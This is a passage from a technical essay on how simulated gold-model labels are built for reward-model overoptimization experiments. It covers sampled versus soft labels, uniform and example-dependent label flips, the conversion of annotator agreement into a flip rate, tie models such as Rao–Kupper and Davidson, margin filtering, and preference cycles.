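This result is slightly surprising because the annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula at every noise level, which made the Bradley–Terry loss the correct one for these labels. Statistical theory favours the correct likelihood when data are plentiful and the model can represent the truth, but neither condition clearly held with one label per pair and a small network on top of frozen features. Sun and colleagues also used a single default configuration for each method, so tuning might change the noise level at which one loss overtakes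 the other. The result is good evidence that the labelling temperature can change which training method looks best, but weaker evidence about proxies built by fine-tuning a whole language model, which most overoptimization experiments use.

### How many draws it takes to see a margin

In principle, sampled labels reveal the margin as well as the winner, because the frequency of upsets depends on it. In practice this can take a lot of labels. If the experimenter draws *n* labels for the same pair and converts the winning frequency back into a gap, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

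$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{T}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

For a true gap of 1, the number of draws needed to bring this down to 0.1 is:

| *T* | P(better response wins) | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | about 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | about 240 |
| 1 | 0.73 | about 510 |
| 2 | 0.62 | about 1,700 |

Reward gaps are hard to learn from the labels when the temperature is too low or too high. At a low temperature there are almost no upsets, where the worse response wins, and at a high one upsets are so common that a small difference in their frequency is hard to detect. The best temperature for learning a particular gap is about 0.42 times the gap, where the better response wins 92% of the time, so no single *T* is best for every pair. The term *p*(1 − *p*) also appears in the denominator of an error bound that Sun and colleagues derive for neural reward models, and they conclude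 that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

A reward model does not need hundreds of labels for each pair because it can pool evidence from similar pairs, but sampling may still not help with small datasets. *ResponseRank* includes a simulation in which small neural networks were trained on 50 comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, using either argmax labels or sampled labels, 8% of which were wrong. Over 100 runs, the networks ordered new pairs correctly 77.7% of the time with argmax labels and only slightly less often, 76.9%, with sampled labels. Sampling did not improve the predicted gap sizes, whose correlation with the true sizes was 0.53 in both cases.

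### Soft labels

An experimenter with a gold model can stop after the third step and use the probability *p* directly in the loss as a soft label, instead of sampling a label.

Soft and sampled labels give the same loss on average. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label *y*, so averaging it over many draws replaces *y* with its mean *p*, which gives the soft-label loss. If Δ is the proxy's reward gap, the slope of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − *y* for a sampled label and σ(Δ) − *p* for a soft one. These slopes have the same average, but sampling adds a variance of *p*(1 − *p*).

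The difference is large for close pairs. If *p* = 0.62 and the proxy currently scores both responses equally, the soft label always gives a slope of −0.12, which moves the proxy slightly in the right direction. A sampled label gives −0.5 with probability 0.62 and +0.5 with probability 0.38, so it moves the proxy in the wrong direction more than a third of the time. It takes about 16 sampled labels to reduce the random error in their average slope to 0.12, the size of the average slope itself.

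Sampled and soft labels can produce different proxies even though their average loss is the same. Experimenters usually draw each label once and reuse it in every pass over the data. A flexible proxy can then memorize individual draws, including those where the response with the lower gold score won, and keep lowering its loss by widening the score gaps for those pairs. With soft labels, the loss for each pair is lowest at a finite gap, *d*/*T*. Redrawing the labels before every pass would bring sampled training closer to soft training. With either kind of label, the proxy learns gaps in units of *T*, so its scores need to be multiplied by *T* before comparison with gold scores.

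Soft labels therefore give the proxy the margin itself. For the earlier responses *A*, *B* and *C*, with gold scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.0, the soft label at *T* = 1 is 0.52 for *A* over *B* and 0.88 for *A* over *C*. Together, these labels imply that *B* beats *C* by 1.9, although nobody has compared the two. The votes "*A* over *B*" and "*A* over *C*" don't show how *B* compares with *C*. *ResponseRank* uses the same kind of inference to argue that preference strength helps a reward model generalize. It tries to recover strength from clues such as how quickly a person answered, but warns that these clues are noisy and vary between annotators.

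*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes two ways to obtain soft labels: averaging several people's votes, or computing the probability from a model. Its experiments use the second. The researchers had a large language model, PaLM 2-L, estimate the probability that each of two responses was better, and averaged the estimates over both orders of presentation to reduce position bias. They then trained smaller models with DPO, either on these soft labels or on binary labels made by picking the more probable winner (argmax).

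Policies trained on soft labels with the ordinary cross-entropy loss were the best on average at predicting which response the labelling model would prefer. Those trained on binary labels were 94% accurate on pairs like the ones they had seen, but only 62% accurate on pairs that included responses from GPT-4. Yet the soft-label policies often wrote worse text. On a dataset of everyday plans, PaLM 2-L preferred their plans to GPT-4's only 36% of the time, compared with 66% for the policies trained on binary labels.

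The paper illustrates the problem with a toy task in which many of the training examples are poor. A policy that learns the preference probabilities accurately still tends to produce the poor but common answers, because its reward gaps are too small to outweigh the high starting probability of those answers. Binary labels exaggerate the gaps, which pushes the policy further from its starting point. To address the problem, the paper gives less weight to pairs with preference probabilities near 50%, which raised the win rate against GPT-4 to 72%.

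This is a drawback of soft labels in DPO, but it is probably weak evidence against using them to train a separate proxy. Exaggerated reward gaps act like a weaker KL penalty, and an experimenter with a separate reward model can adjust that penalty directly. The size of the gaps has no effect on best-of-*n*. For a separate proxy, the better predictions on unfamiliar responses seem more relevant, since optimization produces such responses.

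Soft labels clearly carry more information per pair than human data. A single vote is always 0 or 1, and the average of five votes can only be a multiple of 0.2. To estimate a probability of 0.62 with a standard error of 0.05, an experimenter would need about 94 people to vote on the same pair.

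## Flipping labels at random

An experimenter can also add noise by reversing argmax labels at a fixed flip rate, *e*, regardless of the margin. Bradley–Terry sampling is equivalent to reversing each argmax label with probability σ(−margin/*T*), so its flip rate varies with the margin. In the worked example with normally distributed scores, sampling at *T* = 1 made 27.5% of the labels wrong. The table compares these sampled labels with uniform flips at the same overall rate.

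| Margin | Chance of a wrong label, uniform flips | Chance of a wrong label, sampling at *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 0.7% |

In that example, about 16% of pairs have a margin above 2. These pairs account for 16% of the errors under uniform flips but only about 4% under sampling.

### No scalar reward produces uniform flips

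Suppose the gold model ranks *A* above *B* and *B* above *C*, and the flip rate is 25%. Then *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C* and *A* beats *C* with the same probability, 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of each pair equal a score gap, and score gaps add up:

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ C)}{P(C\succ A)} = \log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)} + \log\frac{P(B\succ C)}{P(C\succ B)}$$

Both terms on the right are log 3, or 1.10, so the left side must be log 9, and *A* should beat *C* 90% of the time. In the labels, *A* wins 75% of the time, so no three scores can match them. The same holds for any flip rate *e* strictly between 0 and 50%, because log((1 − *e*)/*e*) would have to equal twice itself. Changing the temperature doesn't help, since it multiplies every term by the same number.

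Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) make the same contrast for simulated robot trainers in *Residual Reward Models*, writing that flips inject labels "that no reward function can explain". Strictly, no reward function can explain the frequencies of these labels, but any single wrong label could also have come from sampling.

What does a proxy learn from such labels? Suppose the three pairs are equally common and the proxy can give each response any score. The problem looks the same if we reverse the ranking and all the labels, so the best scores are evenly spaced, with a gap *g* between neighbours and 2*g* between *A* and *C*. With unlimited data, the slope of the loss for a pair is the predicted probability minus 0.75. Setting the total slope with respect to *g* to zero gives

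$$2\,[\sigma(g)-0.75] + 2\,[\sigma(2g)-0.75] = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma(g)+\sigma(2g)=1.5$$

The solution is *g* ≈ 0.76. The proxy predicts that *A* beats *B* 68% of the time and *C* 82% of the time, so it is underconfident about neighbouring pairs and overconfident about the outer pair. The order is right, but the spacing does not depend on the gold scores, as with argmax labels. The best scores are finite, which they are not with argmax labels.

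The proxy can also rank responses in the wrong order if some pairs are much more common than others. Suppose there is a fourth response, *D*, that is better than the other three, and nearly all comparisons are *D* against *A*, *D* against *C*, and *B* against *C*. The proxy can fit these three pairs perfectly by scoring the better response in each 1.10 higher. *A* and *C* then have equal scores, and *B* scores 1.10 above both, although the gold model prefers *A* to *B*. There are too few direct comparisons of *A* with *B* to outweigh the rest. Sampled labels don't have this problem, because the gold scores fit every pair at once, however often each one appears.

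The usual overoptimization pipeline avoids this failure. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same policy, a sufficiently flexible proxy ranks responses by how often they beat a random draw from that policy, and flipping labels at a uniform rate below 50% doesn't change that ranking.

### Converting agreement into a flip rate

Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of their gold labels in one version of their experiment. They justified the figure by saying that human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time, and elsewhere they put agreement at 60–75%. But the rate at which two annotators disagree with each other is different from either annotator's error rate.

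Suppose two annotators flip labels independently, each at rate *e*. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e), \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 75% implies a flip rate of about 15%, and a flip rate of 25% implies agreement of 62.5%. Agreement rates of 60–75% correspond to flip rates from 28% down to 15%, so a 25% flip rate is defensible for simulating annotators near the noisy end of that range, but too high for annotators who disagree a quarter of the time.

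The 25% figure would follow directly if the 75% measured how often annotators matched a correct answer. Published figures mix this kind of agreement with agreement between annotators. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, quote 76% for human agreement with the collected labels in a summarization dataset and 73% for agreement between annotators on general instructions. The 73% figure implies a flip rate of 16%.

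The conversion assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. If both tend to favour the longer response, they will agree on many wrong answers, and the formula will understate their error rate. The conversion also treats every disagreement as a mistake by one of the annotators, although two people can have different preferences.

### What flips cost in data

A label is +1 if it favours the better response and −1 if it favours the worse one. If labellers find a pair difficult and choose the better response 55% of the time, the average label is 0.10. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random reduces the share favouring the better response to 52.5% and the average label to 0.05. In general, flipping each label with probability *e* multiplies it by a random sign whose average is (1 − *e*) − *e*, so the average label is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*.

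The flips halve the signal, but the noise hardly changes because each label is still +1 or −1. Before the flips, it takes about 400 votes for the average to be two standard errors above zero. After them, it takes about 1,600, four times as many, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes.

The same thing happens when a linear model learns from many different pairs. Let *x* be the difference between two responses on some feature, such as length, and let the label *s* now be +1 if the first response won and −1 if it lost. A least-squares fit depends on the average of *s* times *x*. Random flips multiply that average by 1 − 2*e*, while its sampling error stays about the same as long as the feature explains little of any one label. Matching the precision of the unflipped data then takes 1/(1 − 2*e*)², or equivalently 1/(2*a* − 1), times as many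 comparisons.

| Flip rate | Agreement between two annotators | Signal left | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 15% | 74.5% | 0.7 | 2 times |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 30% | 58% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 52% | 0.2 | 25 times |

Mistaking 25% disagreement for a 25% flip rate therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed. By this rule, the 46,000 comparisons that Coste and colleagues used are equivalent to about 11,500 unflipped ones at a flip rate of 25%, but about 23,000 at 15%.

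The rule is a rough guide, and it can be too optimistic when the original labels have no noise. One argmax label is enough to identify the better of two responses, but at a 25% flip rate a majority vote needs nine labels to be right 95% of the time.

If the flip rate is known, the training loss can correct for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known, uniform rate in its theory and tunes it by cross-validation in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

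$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{label as given}) - e\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2e}$$

When the corrected loss is averaged over the random flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel, leaving the original loss. An experimenter who made the flips knows *e* exactly, which nobody does for human labels. But the correction doesn't recover the information lost to the flips. At *e* = 0.25 and equal proxy scores, each label's gradient is twice as large as it would be without the correction, and a quarter of these gradients point in the wrong direction. At *e* = 0.5 the formula divides by zero. With argmax labels, the correction also brings back a loss that no finite scores can minimize.

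### Simulated teachers for robots

Much of the evidence on flips comes from simulated robots. In this work a teacher compares two short segments of behaviour, and the simulator's own reward function takes the place of the gold reward model. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around a configurable teacher that labels each pair as follows:

1. If neither segment's total reward reaches a minimum, discard the pair.
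2. If the two totals are within a set distance of each other, label the pair a tie.
3. Otherwise, draw a winner from the Bradley–Terry model, with a constant β that multiplies the reward gap. A discount factor can give later moments in the segment more weight, to imitate a short-sighted teacher.
4. Reverse the result with probability *e*.

With steps 3 and 4 both on, the better segment is labeled as preferred with probability *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, where *p* is the Bradley–Terry probability. This probability never exceeds 1 − *e*, however wide the margin.

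Lee and colleagues tested one departure from the perfect teacher at a time. Their "Mistake" teacher follows the argmax rule and flips 10% of its labels. Their "Stoc" teacher samples with β = 1 and makes no further flips. They trained two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly with the Mistake or Stoc teacher. Replacing the 0 and 1 targets with 0.05 and 0.95, a common remedy called label smoothing, made little difference.

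We can't tell from these results which kind of noise is worse, because the tasks have different reward scales. Setting β = 1 therefore produces a different error rate on each task, and the rate may not be near 10% on any of them. A later comparison by Cao and colleagues has a similar problem. On a button-pressing task, their baseline succeeded 71.8% of the time with a sampling teacher, 16.0% with 10% flips and 2.3% with 15% flips, but the sampling result comes from a different algorithm and a shorter training run, so only the two flip results are directly comparable.

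Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, varied the flip rate and the amount of data separately. These are their averages for PEBBLE over five runs:

| Task | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 20% flips, twice the labels | 30% flips, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (reward) | 749 | 490 | 230 | 656 | 431 |
| Four-legged walking (reward) | 292 | 171 | 125 | 212 | 165 |
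| Button pressing (success) | 93.1% | 21.6% | 17.8% | 26.2% | 22.0% |

By the rule above, moving from 10% to 20% flips should require (0.8/0.6)², or about 1.8, times as many labels, so doubling the labels should more than make up for the extra flips. Doubling recovers most of the loss for the two-legged walker but almost none for the button. The results vary a lot between runs, but a gap of 67 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance. A likely reason is that these robots generate their own training data. A robot trained with a bad reward model behaves badly, and comparisons between two bad attempts provide little information about how to succeed. Proxies in the standard overoptimization pipeline train on a fixed set of responses, so they don't have this feedback loop.

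### Language reward models tolerate more

Early results for language looked much better. In 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy. Across datasets and model sizes, performance held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong.

The percentages make the models look somewhat better than they are, because random guessing is right half the time. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of that peak even if it were reduced to guessing. The lowest result, 79% for a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, may therefore be a serious loss. The labels also contained errors before any were flipped. If annotators were wrong 15% of the time, randomly flipping 30% of the labels would raise the total error rate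 to 36%, leaving a signal of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

Shen and colleagues found that flipping labels moved the predicted probabilities towards 0.5 without reversing most of them, as we would expect from the shrinking signal. Accuracy doesn't change when a prediction moves closer to 0.5 without crossing it, since a prediction of 0.55 counts as much as one of 0.95. Calibration even improved. On one dataset, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the models trained on unflipped labels were overconfident.

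*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar decline for reward models trained on graded preferences. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% when half the labels were arbitrary and 53.2% when all of them were. For binary labels, making half of them arbitrary is equivalent to flipping 25% of them, because an arbitrary label is right half the time.

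All of these tests measure average accuracy on ordinary responses, which is weak evidence that flips are harmless under optimization.

### Flip rates that depend on the example

Recent work has mostly moved away from uniform flips. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no good reason to assume annotators' errors are unrelated to what they are reading. They model labelling in two stages. The annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, and then something such as distraction reverses it with probability *e*ₓ, which depends on the pair *x*. If the annotator initially prefers a given response with probability *p*, the label favours that response with probability (1 − *e*ₓ)*p* + *e*ₓ(1 − *p*). A logistic regression estimates *e*ₓ from the responses' lengths, how predictable their text is to the language model, and their estimated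 rewards. If *e*ₓ exceeds 50%, training pushes towards the response that the annotator rejected.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also rejects the assumption of uniform noise. Pan and colleagues ran an automatic error detector on five public datasets, and it flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in Anthropic's data and 48% in a dataset of Reddit votes. The two highest figures are hard to accept as error rates, since labels that are wrong 50% of the time carry no information. Pan and colleagues train on responses one at a time, so a good response that lost to a better one may look mislabelled. The spread still suggests no single flip rate suits every dataset.

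Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every comparison its own reliability weight *w*, from 1 for a trusted label to 0 for a reversed one. The probability of the observed label is

$$\tfrac12 + \left(w - \tfrac12\right)m$$

where *m* runs from −1, if the model confidently contradicts the label, to 1, if it confidently agrees. At *w* = ½ the comparison has no effect. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1, so the method changes only labels that the model contradicts. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 10–30% of the labels flipped, its win rate didn't fall as the flip rate rose, and it beat ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels.

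They also prove a limit on what any such method can do. Suppose the true rewards are known, labels come from the Bradley–Terry model, and each label has a 50% chance of having been flipped. The best possible guess about whether one label was flipped is then wrong with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*d*</sup>), where *d* is the margin and *e* here is the base of natural logarithms. That is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Flips are harder to detect on close pairs because unflipped labels often favor the lower-reward response there too. Identifying every flip among *n* comparisons takes margins of about log *n*, or 10.7 for 46,000 comparisons.

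Flips added to argmax labels are much easier to find. Without flips, these labels always favor the option with the higher gold score, so anyone who knew the gold ranking could identify every flip. A proxy can learn much of that ranking from the correct labels, and labels that contradict its confident predictions can then be treated as suspect. Cheng and colleagues' method discards or reverses such labels, and with 20% flips it raised success at button pressing from 21.6% to 92.2%. They also asked five students without robotics training to judge attempted backflips, and nearly 40% of the answers differed from those of an expert's reward function. Their method still beat PEBBLE on the students' labels, but they caution that real annotators' errors may not resemble simulated ones.

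## Handling ties and near-ties

The argmax rule doesn't determine a label when two responses have the same gold score. Sampled and soft labels don't have this problem, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.5 when the scores are equal. When the scores differ slightly, the argmax rule does pick a winner, but if the difference is smaller than the gold model's error, another equally good gold model might score the other response higher.

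### How exact ties arise

Identical responses tie exactly, and they are common for prompts with short answers. Different texts can also tie because of rounding. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 1/16 between 8 and 16, so scores of 9.01 and 9.02 both become 9. A gold model that rates responses from 1 to 5 produces many more ties.

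A gold model that writes its verdict as text may fail to give a valid one, or its choice may depend on which response comes first. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) checked their gold scores against two language models that compared each pair in both orders. Both models always gave an answer, but each chose the same position in both orders for roughly 15–17% of the 294 pairs. Combining the two verdicts turns such a pair into a tie.

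A pair of identical responses does little harm in training. The proxy gives both the same score whatever its parameters are, so the loss is always log 2 and the gradient is zero. But the pair still takes up space in the dataset, and in a test set it moves the measured accuracy towards 50%.

### When the margin is smaller than the gold model's error

Within an experiment, the gold scores are correct by definition, so a margin of 0.01 identifies the better response as reliably as a margin of 3. The gold model's error matters only if the labels should also match human preferences.

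Comparing two gold models gives a rough estimate of the error in their scores. Wang and colleagues define quality as the average of two gold reward models, each standardized to a variance of 1. The two models' scores have a correlation of 0.925, and they give the same response the higher score in 91.4% of 444 pairs. If each score is a shared true value plus an independent error, the error has a variance of 0.075. Averaging the two models halves this variance, and subtracting one response's average from another's doubles it, so the gap between two responses has an error with a standard deviation of √0.075, or 0.27.

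If the scores and errors are normally distributed, a measured margin of 0.1 gives the right order only about 64% of the time, and reaching 95% requires a margin of about 0.46. These figures are probably optimistic, because both gold models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and the calculation treats any error they share as part of the true score.

### Coin flips and labels of 0.5

The simplest way to label an exact tie is to pick the winner at random, as Aouad and colleagues do in their argmax dataset. They cite Gao and colleagues for their labelling rule, but Gao and colleagues describe their labelling only as always picking the higher score, without mentioning ties.

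An experimenter who forgets about ties may break them all in the same direction. In Lee and colleagues' definition of a perfect teacher, the first segment wins if its total reward is higher and the second wins otherwise, so every exact tie goes to the second. This is harmless if the order is random, but if one model always supplied the first response and another the second, ties would favour the second model.

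If the training code accepts fractional labels, labelling a tied pair 0.5 is better than choosing the winner by coin flip or by a fixed rule. This is the soft label for a gap of zero between the gold scores, so it pulls the proxy's two scores together without the sampling noise of a coin flip.

An experimenter can also label near-ties 0.5. This discards their order but adds some information about how far apart the scores are, which argmax labels lack. The earlier responses *A*, *B* and *C* have gold scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.0. Under argmax, these scores had the same average loss, 0.304, as the badly spaced scores 2.0, 0.1 and 0.0. If margins under 0.6 count as ties, *A* and *B* tie and both beat *C*. The average loss is then 0.32 for the gold scores and 0.62 for the badly spaced ones.

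The added information is coarse, since a margin of 0.59 gives a label of 0.5 and a margin of 0.61 gives a label of 1. These ties are also not transitive. With scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0, the first response ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first beats the third.

Lee and colleagues tested this rule in their robot benchmark with an "Equal" teacher that otherwise follows the argmax rule. The cutoff for a tie is 10% of the current policy's average reward over a segment of the same length as those being compared, so it rises as the robot improves. On four-legged walking, the harder of the two walking tasks, the Equal teacher led to better policies than a perfect teacher that always picked a winner. A "Skip" teacher, which discards some pairs, also led to better policies than the perfect teacher.

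The Skip result is weaker evidence about ties than it seems. Lee and colleagues describe this teacher as skipping similar behaviours, but their algorithm skips a pair when both segments have low rewards, however much those rewards differ. The Equal result is more relevant, although the effect may differ in size for randomly chosen pairs. The robots' reward models were trained on pairs where several copies of the model disagreed, which probably included many near-ties.

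### Discarding exact ties

Discarding a tie loses little if the two responses are identical, but it can change the mix of responses in the proxy's training data. Aouad and colleagues excluded identical responses and repeated pairs, then drew more responses until every prompt had 300 usable pairs. If a policy gives the same answer 90% of the time, that answer can make up at most half of the responses in the remaining pairs, so rarer answers are more common in the training data than in the policy's output.

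Raychev and colleagues discarded the pairs that their gold model left unanswered and used each remaining pair twice, once in each order. Their proxies, like the gold model, answer A or B, so including both orders balanced the two answers and prevented a proxy from lowering its loss by favouring one position.

Tie handling differed when the trained proxies supplied labels for policy training. Each proxy judged every new pair in both orders, and the training code added the two verdicts. If the proxy chose the same position twice, the verdicts cancelled out and the code discarded the pair. An unreadable verdict counted as zero, so a single valid verdict was enough to keep a pair.

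A tie between different responses is more useful than a tie between identical ones. If the gold model gives a more accurate response and a clearer one the same score, the tie shows how the model trades accuracy against clarity. A proxy can't learn this from pairs where one response is better in both respects.

### Models with three outcomes

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie, but statisticians have extended it to include one. Rao and Kupper proposed one extension in 1967 and Davidson another in 1970. Both use the score gap *d* = *r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*) and a parameter ν that sets how common ties are. The Rao–Kupper model is

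$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{-d}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)$$

and the Davidson model is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(A \succ B)$$

In both models, replacing *d* with −*d* gives the probability that *B* wins. The probability of a tie is zero at ν = 1 in the Rao–Kupper model and at ν = 0 in the Davidson model, and both then reduce to the Bradley–Terry model.

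Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge perceives the gap with some noise and declares a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, log ν. Davidson required that ties not affect the odds of *A* winning versus *B* winning, so these odds stay at *e* to the power *d*, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets ν to 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson, so that equally good responses tie half the time. The table applies these values to the earlier scores of 1.4 and 0.9 (a margin of 0.5) and to a pair with a margin of 3.

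| Model | Margin | *A* wins | Tie | *B* wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.5 | 62% | – | 38% |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.5 | 35% | 48% | 17% |
| Davidson | 0.5 | 32% | 49% | 19% |
| Bradley–Terry | 3 | 95% | – | 5% |
| Rao–Kupper | 3 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| Davidson | 3 | 67% | 30% | 3% |

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models are similar for close pairs, but Davidson's gives many more ties at wide margins. If an experimenter samples labels from Davidson's model and discards the ties, the remaining labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a proxy trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can still recover the right gap. Discarding ties from Rao–Kupper labels leaves a set that favors the higher-scoring response too often. At a margin of 0.5, *A* wins 68% of the remaining labels instead of 62%, and a proxy trained the same way would learn a gap of 0.75.

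Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO to avoid the usual practice of discarding ties. The developers of Llama 3, for example, discarded pairs of similar responses, and those of Qwen2 paired only the best and worst of several samples. In the translation experiments, Chen and colleagues used BLEURT, an automatic quality metric, much like a gold reward model. A language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair.

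Ordinary DPO treated the slightly higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner. Adding these pairs to the clear ones made translations worse at nearly every distance from the initial policy. It also kept the policy closer to where it started, as we would expect if half the pairs did little to move it. Policies trained on both kinds of pairs with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss did about as well as those trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and did so with a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy. Results on a summarization task were similar.

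The researchers also tested whether the trained models could tell ties from clear preferences. With the weakest of three KL penalties and the Rao–Kupper decision rule, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties. Training on both clear pairs and ties with the Rao–Kupper loss gave 75% and 72%. On tied pairs, the standard deviation of the score gap was 13.2 for the first model and 1.3 for the second. The model trained without ties therefore usually scored one of two equally good translations much higher than the other.

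These results are for DPO policies, and half the translation pairs were ties that the researchers had picked for their closeness, so the results are weaker evidence about separate reward models trained on ordinary pairs.

### Discarding close pairs

Wang and colleagues keep only pairs whose gold scores differ by at least 0.1 standard deviations. They had six responses to each of 20,000 prompts and kept at most six pairs per prompt. This left 117,407 pairs out of a maximum of 120,000, so the threshold reduced the dataset only slightly. The threshold is well below the estimated error of 0.27, so the order of many remaining pairs is probably uncertain.

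A higher threshold can help when the labels are noisy. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's human preference data and used it to estimate the margin of every pair. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the widest margins and used those models to train policies. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the best win rate for each way of selecting pairs.

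| Base model | All pairs | Random subset | Widest margins | Share kept by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The gains are large, although choosing the best of several subset sizes makes both kinds of subset look somewhat better than they are. Filtering out too much data generally hurt, and keeping 50–60% usually worked best. The filtered reward models were about as accurate as the others on test data. They did better on "calibrated accuracy", but this is the average probability a model gives to the human choice, so it can rise just because the model becomes more confident.

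The benefit probably comes mostly from removing unreliable labels. When GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each, its 12 judgments all agreed on more than half of the fifth with the widest margins, but on less than 40% of the fifth with the narrowest. Sampled labels are also unreliable on close pairs, so a margin filter could help with them too. Argmax labels always match the gold order, so a filter has no wrong labels to remove. It might still help a small proxy that can't get every pair right, by limiting training to the pairs where choosing the wrong response loses the most gold reward.

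Margin filters also make a proxy look more accurate. Suppose the gold scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent normal noise with the same variance. This proxy orders 75% of all pairs correctly. The table shows how the same proxy's accuracy changes when we drop close pairs from the test set. The last column shows how often two simulated annotators agree on the remaining pairs if we sample their labels at *T* = 1.

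| Smallest margin kept | Pairs dropped | Proxy accuracy | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 76% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 82% | 69% |
| 1 | 52% | 88% | 75% |

In this example, dropping the fraction *f* of pairs with the smallest gold margins raises the measured accuracy by *f*/4. At a threshold of 1, the simulated annotators agree on only 54% of the dropped pairs, so the filter removes the cases they disagree about most. If human disagreement is also concentrated in pairs with small gold margins, the filtered dataset will contain less disagreement than real preference data.

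Wang and colleagues apply their threshold to both training and test pairs. This is fair for comparing their proxies with each other, and a threshold of 0.1 probably inflates accuracy only slightly. But their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with those from unfiltered test sets. Keeping the close pairs in the test set, or reporting accuracy separately for different margins, would avoid the problem.

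Close pairs also become more important under optimization, because the best responses tend to have similar scores. If gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses differ by 1.13 on average, but the best two out of ten differ by only 0.54. A proxy's accuracy on widely separated pairs therefore gives little information about how well it chooses between the top candidates in best-of-*n*.

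## Transitive labels and human preference cycles

Argmax labels from a single gold score are always transitive when no scores are tied. For *A* to beat *B*, *B* to beat *C* and *C* to beat *A*, the scores would have to satisfy *r*(*A*) > *r*(*B*) > *r*(*C*) > *r*(*A*), which is impossible because *r*(*A*) can't be greater than itself. The same argument rules out longer cycles. But if three responses have equal scores and a separate coin flip decides each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

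Human labels are not guaranteed to be transitive, and no single score can reproduce a real preference cycle. How much this matters depends on how often human preferences form cycles.

### Cycles that come from sampling

Labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model can form cycles by chance. With the earlier gold scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.0 for *A*, *B* and *C*, the probability at *T* = 1 that *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C* and *C* beats *A* is 0.525 × 0.870 × 0.119, or 5.4%. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so the three labels form a cycle about 11% of the time. In the worked example with normally distributed scores, the average cycle rate is about 15% at *T* = 1 and 7% at *T* = 0.5. The rate can't exceed 25%, which is the rate for labels chosen by coin flip.

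The underlying probabilities contain no cycle, because the response with the higher score is more likely to win each comparison. With enough votes per pair, the majority preferences follow the order of the scores.

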